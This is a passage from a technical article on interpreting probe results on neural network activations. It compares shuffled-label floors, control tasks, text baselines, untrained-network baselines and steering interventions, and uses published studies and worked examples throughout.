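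| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Small network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Logistic probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy was lower on the random copy of GPT-2 than on the trained one for all three methods, so it doesn't depend only on the probe. Selectivity also gave a misleading picture of the prefix, which was the least selective method on the trained model but learned almost nothing from the random one. On the random model, the prefix identified 13.1% of the real tags, compared with 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag.

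The objection is correct, but it concerns the interpretation more than the method. A trained network can't contain randomly drawn tags, so the probe has to memorise them. But it must first identify the word to apply them, and how easily it can do so depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of ELMo's layers relies on this. Selectivity is most useful for comparing several probes on the same activations. When the probe is the same and the activations differ, differences in control accuracy show how easily the probe can identify words from each set.

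### Is memorisation a fault?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best solution is therefore a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3% of the test tokens are new words and the most common tag is correct for 13% of those, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%.

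This simplicity is an advantage for measuring memorisation, because a probe can do well only by memorising. But Pimentel and colleagues also question whether a probe should be penalised for memorising, because people learn words that way and choosing probes for their selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that the part of speech is decodable, a probe can legitimately decode it by identifying each word and assigning its usual tag. But a researcher who claims that the network uses the sentence to determine whether "love" is a noun or a verb needs to rule out this explanation for the probe's accuracy.

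Pimentel and colleagues would choose probes by accuracy alone. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R, which is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's expected cross-entropy on new data. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, which brings the estimate closer to the true value. From this point of view, it makes no difference whether the activations encode the tag or the probe has learned the task.

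They accept the awkward consequence that, if every sentence produces different activations, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network, because the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself. They acknowledge that other researchers may care about how easily a probe can extract the information, and they call for a rigorous measure of this. A claim about linear decodability is a claim about ease of extraction. The restriction to linear probes is part of the claim, so a more powerful probe would test a different one.

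Pimentel and colleagues propose an alternative to control tasks that keeps the real tags and removes the context from the activations. They replace each activation with a fixed vector for its word type and measure how much more uncertain the tag becomes. For English, the uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with a fixed word vector, and to 0.23 with the activations of BERT, another language model. Context therefore reduced the uncertainty by a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61. The estimated gain from context was positive in only five of the eleven languages tested. Unlike selectivity, this comparison measures how much context contributes to the real task.

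Voita and Titov (2020) proposed description-length probing, which measures how easily a label can be extracted. Barez and colleagues describe it as accounting for both a probe's accuracy and its complexity. Suppose two people have the activations of the 200 statements, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, 200 balanced labels take 200 bits. To save bits, the sender can send the first 20 labels, train a probe on them, use its predictions to encode the next 20, and continue, retraining each time. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe soon predicts them well and the total is small. If each identity has its own random label, the first example of every identity still takes about one bit, so the total stays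 higher even if the final probe is very accurate. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes became more selective when trained on fewer sentences, which suggests that learning the real tags takes fewer examples than memorising random ones.

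## What else can produce a score above the floor?

When a probe scores above a correctly computed shuffled-label floor, the labels and activations are related, but the reason may be uninteresting. The wording of the input may reveal the label. A probe on an untrained network of the same shape may score just as well. Or the activations may contain the label even though the model doesn't use it. Shuffling can't exclude any of these explanations, because it breaks the relation between labels and activations regardless of what produced that relation.

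### When the words give the label away

A language model computes its activations from the input text, so a word that predicts the label can also raise the probe's score. Researchers measure this effect by training a text baseline, a classifier that uses only the text, on the same examples.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the emotion in short descriptions of personal situations. They used 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions and averaged the activations over the tokens. They trained logistic probes on 80% of the descriptions and tested them on the other 800. Their text baseline was a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to rare words.

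| Classifier | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the model's word vectors, before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Text baseline | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores 53 points above the shuffled-label result, and word counts alone account for 44 of those points. Word counts do this well because people describing their feelings use phrases such as "I was scared" and "I'm so thankful". The remaining nine points are too many to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference between two such accuracies is about 2.4 points on 800 descriptions, even if their errors are unrelated.

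The gain also varied between pairs of emotions. When Bollepally and colleagues trained classifiers on two emotions at a time, the activations beat the text baseline by 10.5 points for "furious" and "grateful" but did slightly worse than the baseline for "afraid" and "terrified" (60.3% against 61.4%).

A probe can beat a text baseline even if the model hasn't combined the words. A word-count classifier is trained only on the words in its training examples, while a language model has learned from a huge amount of other text. If "livid" appeared only in the test descriptions, the word-count classifier couldn't use it, but the model's vector for "livid" might resemble its vector for "furious". The probe on the word vectors tests this explanation. It did no better than word counts, so the nine extra points probably come from what the later layers do with the words.

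In an extreme case, a text classifier scores so high that the activations can add almost nothing. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes on activations from the small model Qwen3-0.6B to distinguish 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions. The AUROC was 1.000 with the real labels and 0.482 with random ones, but a TF-IDF classifier reached 0.991. The probe made one mistake in 400, and the text baseline made 16. Nabi had already matched the two groups for length, because the number of tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.994 in an earlier version of the dataset. This removed most of the length clue but left the vocabulary of maths problems in place.

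Some datasets are designed to make the words less useful for predicting the label. XSTest, a collection of 450 requests, pairs harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models to tell the two apart. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.878 and 0.931. The best of several text baselines, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. A baseline on single words reached only 0.679, so using it as the comparison would have made the probes' advantage look larger.

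The advantage shrank when Tsatsos tested the same classifiers on requests from another collection, OR-Bench. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text baseline scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A margin over a text baseline therefore applies only to the dataset it was measured on, and for a probe meant to detect harmful requests, it should be measured on several. Tsatsos cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which word counts did as well as probes at detecting malicious requests, and both failed on new kinds of data.

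For a fair comparison, both classifiers need the same folds and the same opportunity for tuning. In the invented example, suppose the probe labels 116 of the 200 statements correctly and a text baseline 110, and that exactly one of them is right on 60 statements, the probe on 33 and the text baseline on 27. If the two were equally good, the difference would typically be about √60, or eight statements, so a difference of six is little evidence that the probe is better. The probe could therefore beat its shuffled-label floor with a p-value of 0.020 and still give no evidence of anything beyond the wording.

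### Removing length from the activations

A researcher can try to remove the suspected clue from the activations instead of comparing the probe with a rival classifier. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for 444 programming tasks. The label was whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct's first attempt at each task passed the tests, which happened about 40% of the time. The probe used the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. The procedure resembled the one in the invented example, with scaling, PCA that kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance, and a logistic probe. Di Cicco chose the layer and penalty within the training data.

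Longer prompts might describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each entry hⱼ of the activation in the training data and subtracted its prediction:

h̃ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × prompt length).

The average AUROC over 50 random splits was 0.881 with the original activations and 0.842 after this correction. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and three nonlinear classifiers using only length did no better. Di Cicco reports no shuffled-label baseline, but length alone would easily have beaten one. For random rankings of 444 tasks with this pass rate, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.028, so 0.657 is more than five standard deviations above chance.

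The correction removes only a linear relation between an entry and prompt length. If an entry were high for both very short and very long prompts, the fitted line could be flat, and subtracting it would leave the information about length in place. This seems to matter little here, since even the nonlinear classifiers didn't predict success well from length.

Task difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers. If the tiers were equally large and the model passed 80% of the easy tasks, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, predicting success from the tier alone would give an AUROC of 0.85, about the same as the corrected probe. Di Cicco reports no baseline that uses the tiers or the words of the prompt. The result supports the claim that success is decodable before the model writes anything, but it doesn't show that the model has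 information about its own abilities beyond how hard a task looks.

### Placing a score between a baseline and a ceiling

A text baseline also changes what counts as a large improvement. Moving from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the distance to a perfect score, while moving from 0.10 to 0.30 closes less than a quarter. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting the share of the available improvement that a probe achieves:

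U = (R²_probe − R²_floor) / (R²_ceiling − R²_floor).

R² is the share of the variation in the target that a predictor explains. Garg's "floor" has nothing to do with shuffled labels. It is the best R² available from a deliberately limited description O of the input, such as the spelling of a name. For a target T,

R²_floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where Var(T | O) is the variation in the target that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. In practice, Garg usually estimates both levels by training several linear and nonlinear predictors.

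One calculation uses published probes that predict the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of Llama-2-70B. Their R² was 0.91. Garg trained a baseline on sequences of two to four characters in the places' names, and it reached 0.61. With a ceiling of 1,

U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

The probes therefore achieved 77% of the improvement that spelling had left available.

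The ceiling matters when the input doesn't determine the target. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, a problem for which the exact floor and ceiling can be calculated. When sampling noise came to dominate the data, a probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U, the fraction of the range from floor to ceiling that the probe reached, was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it, so the lower R² reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation.

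Reducing the activations can also lower U. Garg reduced the activations of scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, to 64 principal components but used the full inputs for the floor and ceiling. The probe achieved between 28% and 57% of the available improvement on four real datasets, and the PCA may have caused some of the shortfall.

### Four published claims against a text baseline

Garg then applied the method to four well-known claims about what language models and similar networks represent. The table shows some of the results, measured by R² for the places and by accuracy for the rest.

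| Target | Baseline without the network | Linear probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of New York City places, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons, Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
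| Gender of a user, Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that probes could predict the coordinates of places from their names. The result holds up for the world and the United States. For New York City, the baseline's 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the 70B model's score, while the 7B model's score of 0.22 is below it. Place names there often contain boroughs and numbers, so these scores can't show whether either model has a map of the city.

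In Othello, a player who places a disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Garg's baseline used which player had placed each disc and ignored flips, but it still labelled 80% of the squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white did worse, so it gives no evidence that OthelloGPT tracks the flips. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" labelled 99% correctly, which is hard to explain unless the model tracks them. A nonlinear probe for black and white labelled 89% correctly, closing 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The choice of label therefore affects both whether a linear probe succeeds and whether its score is evidence about the rules of the game.

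Text baselines were close to chance on most of the truth datasets of Marks and Tegmark, including the city statements, where one had an accuracy of 0.46. The exceptions were comparisons such as whether one number is larger than another, where they scored 0.97 to 0.99. A high probe score on those comparisons is therefore weak evidence by itself. Training on the comparisons and testing on Spanish–English translations is far more informative, because the text baseline fell to 0.49 on that test while the published probes still scored 0.97.

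The fourth claim was that a chat model forms a representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues (2024) had probed conversations in which language models played users with known attributes. Text baselines predicted the attributes with 0.92 to 0.98 accuracy, about the same as the probes, and did equally well from the user's messages alone. When Garg trained them on one model's conversations and tested them on another's, their accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so they had partly learned the first model's writing style. The role-played users' messages contained clues to the attributes, so high probe accuracy neither supports nor refutes the claim.

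*How High Is 0.6?* is a single-author preprint, and its scale depends on the choice of ceiling and text baseline. The ceiling of 1 is exact for Othello, because the moves determine the board, but it is an assumption for the language models. If the true ceiling is lower, a positive U should be higher, while a better text baseline would lower U. U also becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. For the four user attributes, it ranged from −0.24 to 0.27, although the probes and baselines differed by at most two points. In such cases Garg compares the raw scores, which requires no assumption about the ceiling.

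A low U can also understate what the activations add. A layer may have discarded some details of the text while adding something new, and its probe could then score below the text baseline. A researcher can check for this by training a classifier on the text features and activations together. For black and white Othello squares, adding the activations did not improve a linear classifier's accuracy, which was 0.768 without them and 0.767 with them. For "mine" and "theirs", adding them raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989.

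### An untrained network may do as well

A probe may clearly beat guessing without using anything the network learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of brain locations tested found locations whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for similar results in AI by applying probes to networks with random weights.

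The test randomizes the network's weights instead of the labels. Each time, the researcher gives a copy of the network new random weights, runs the same inputs through it, trains the same kind of probe on the real labels, and records the score. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffles, except that b is now the number of untrained networks whose probes score at least as high as the trained network's.

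In the paper's first experiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the review was positive or negative. They scored the probes with ten-fold cross-validation and did the same for 100 randomly reinitialised BERTs. Every layer of the trained network scored well above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so training may have made a difference that this test couldn't establish.

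A probe can predict sentiment even from an untrained BERT with random weights. The network gives every word a random vector, but "terrible" gets the same vector in every sentence. The average over a sentence is then roughly a compressed list of its words, much like a random projection of its word counts. A probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" suggests a negative review. The random layers that follow distort this information without erasing it, so the untrained network in effect provides a text baseline.

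For the same reason, a probe on an untrained network can legitimately score above its shuffled-label floor, as Zare's results with an untrained copy of REVE suggested on the seizure task.

The second experiment probed for parts of speech in 500 sentences of news text. The probes on the trained BERT did best in the middle layers. Only those layers remained significantly above the random networks, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always chose the most common tag.

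In the third experiment, the researchers used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the coordinates of world places. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers gave a slightly higher R² than the random ones. By the final layers this difference was about 25 standard deviations, mainly because the random networks differed so little from one another.

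A trained network's advantage over one with all its weights randomised can come from anything it learned, including the meanings of single words, whereas randomising everything except the word vectors isolates what the later layers learned to do with them. A spelling baseline can still be harder to beat than either randomised network. Garg's spelling baseline for world places reached 0.61, well above the linear probe's score on Pythia's word vectors, although Garg allowed nonlinear predictors and used a different split of the data.

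*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests other replacements, such as partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Rotations would be useless here because they don't change the predictions of a plain L2-penalised probe, so every rotated copy would get the same score as the original. Scaling the entries after the rotation would change the predictions somewhat, but it still wouldn't remove the information about the label.

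### What the untrained network can't rule out

Random networks preserve much of their input, so a layer that fails to beat them may still contain the label. The paper answers a sceptical reading of the part-of-speech result by arguing that much of this information is available in the word vectors and survives random layers. If a probe scores 0.80 on a trained layer, between 0.77 and 0.82 on untrained networks, and about 0.50 with shuffled labels, then the label is decodable from the trained layer, but the scores don't support the claim that training made it easier to decode.

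Untrained networks, unlike shuffled labels, test whether this kind of architecture would allow the same predictions if the network were untrained. A probe can therefore score above the shuffled-label baseline but not above the untrained-network baseline.

Testing against untrained networks also takes more computation. A researcher can reuse stored activations for every shuffle, but 100 untrained networks require 100 passes over all the inputs. With only 20 networks, the lowest possible p-value is barely below 0.05, which is too close to the threshold to allow a correction for choosing the best of several layers.

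### Present in the activations but unused

Even if a probe beats the shuffles, the text baseline and the untrained networks, the model may not use the information when it produces its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy raised this question in *Probing the Probing Paradigm: Does Probing Accuracy Entail Task Relevance?* (2021). *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), as work that altered representations to test whether they matter for behaviour.

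Such a test changes an activation h while the model is running and compares the output with the unchanged run. If v is a direction of length 1, the researcher can remove whatever h contains along it,

h′ = h − (h·v)v,

or push h along it by a chosen amount α, which is known as steering:

h′ = h + αv.

A third option is to replace the activation with one from another input, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto.

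Steering tests also need a baseline, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt the output. The usual baseline is a push of the same size in a random direction. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of language models that write code, uses shuffled labels as the baseline for its probes and random directions for its steering.

Recent experiments suggest that the best direction for predicting a label is often a poor one for changing the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment, ranging from the plain difference between the two class averages to a version adjusted for how the activations vary within each class. It evaluated steering at a fixed level of side effects. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference than the best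 probing direction was.

This fits the way a logistic probe adjusts its weights to cancel interference from other features. The adjustment helps the probe predict the label, but the rest of the network may not respond to the same weighted combination of activations.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar separation between effects on the probe and effects on the model's answers when they removed features from the activations instead of adding a direction. Removing features that only their truth probe relied on shifted the probe's output by 0.24 on a relative scale, compared with 0.05 for features that both the probe and the model's answer relied on. Yet removing even the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's direction changed the answers much less than removing the shared features did. Removing the shared features mostly changed answers from "True" to "False", whether or not that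 was correct, so these features influenced the model's decision without making it more accurate.

Kirin tried to steer a model towards correct answers, using his probe's weights and six other directions or trained adjustments. To test the intervention, he first checked that a push of zero left the text unchanged and that stronger pushes had stronger effects. Both were true, but none of the seven methods changed the outputs in the intended way. His evaluations were small, so they could have missed a weak effect.

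An intervention can fail even if the model uses the label, because the researcher chose the wrong direction or because the model has more than one copy of the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the second problem with a tiny network in which two units each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit alone to 0 never changes the output, because the other still has the copy. A researcher who tested each unit separately would conclude that the network used neither, although setting both to 0 makes the output 0 every time.

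A successful push shows only that the direction can influence the output, since a strong push may produce activations that never occur in normal use. Removing a direction gives better evidence about normal use if the output changes and removing random directions has little effect. Jalal-Kamali's experiment on derails met this standard, but its direction came from the difference between class averages, not from the probe's weights.

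Each reference level therefore belongs with a particular claim.

| Reference level | Claim that a clearly higher result can support |
|---|---|
| Nominal chance | The predictions are better than guessing, if the margin exceeds the sampling error |
| Shuffled-label floor | The labels and activations are related in a way that the whole procedure can detect |
| Control task | The probe learns the real labels better than arbitrary labels for words or other identities |
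| Length or another single property | The activations predict the label better than that property does |
| Text baseline | The activations predict the label better than the wording does, for the text classifiers and data used |
| Network with all weights random | Training made the label easier to decode |
| Network with trained word vectors and random layers | Training the later layers made the label easier to decode |
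| Random directions, in an intervention | Changing the activations along the chosen direction affects the output more than an arbitrary change of the same size |
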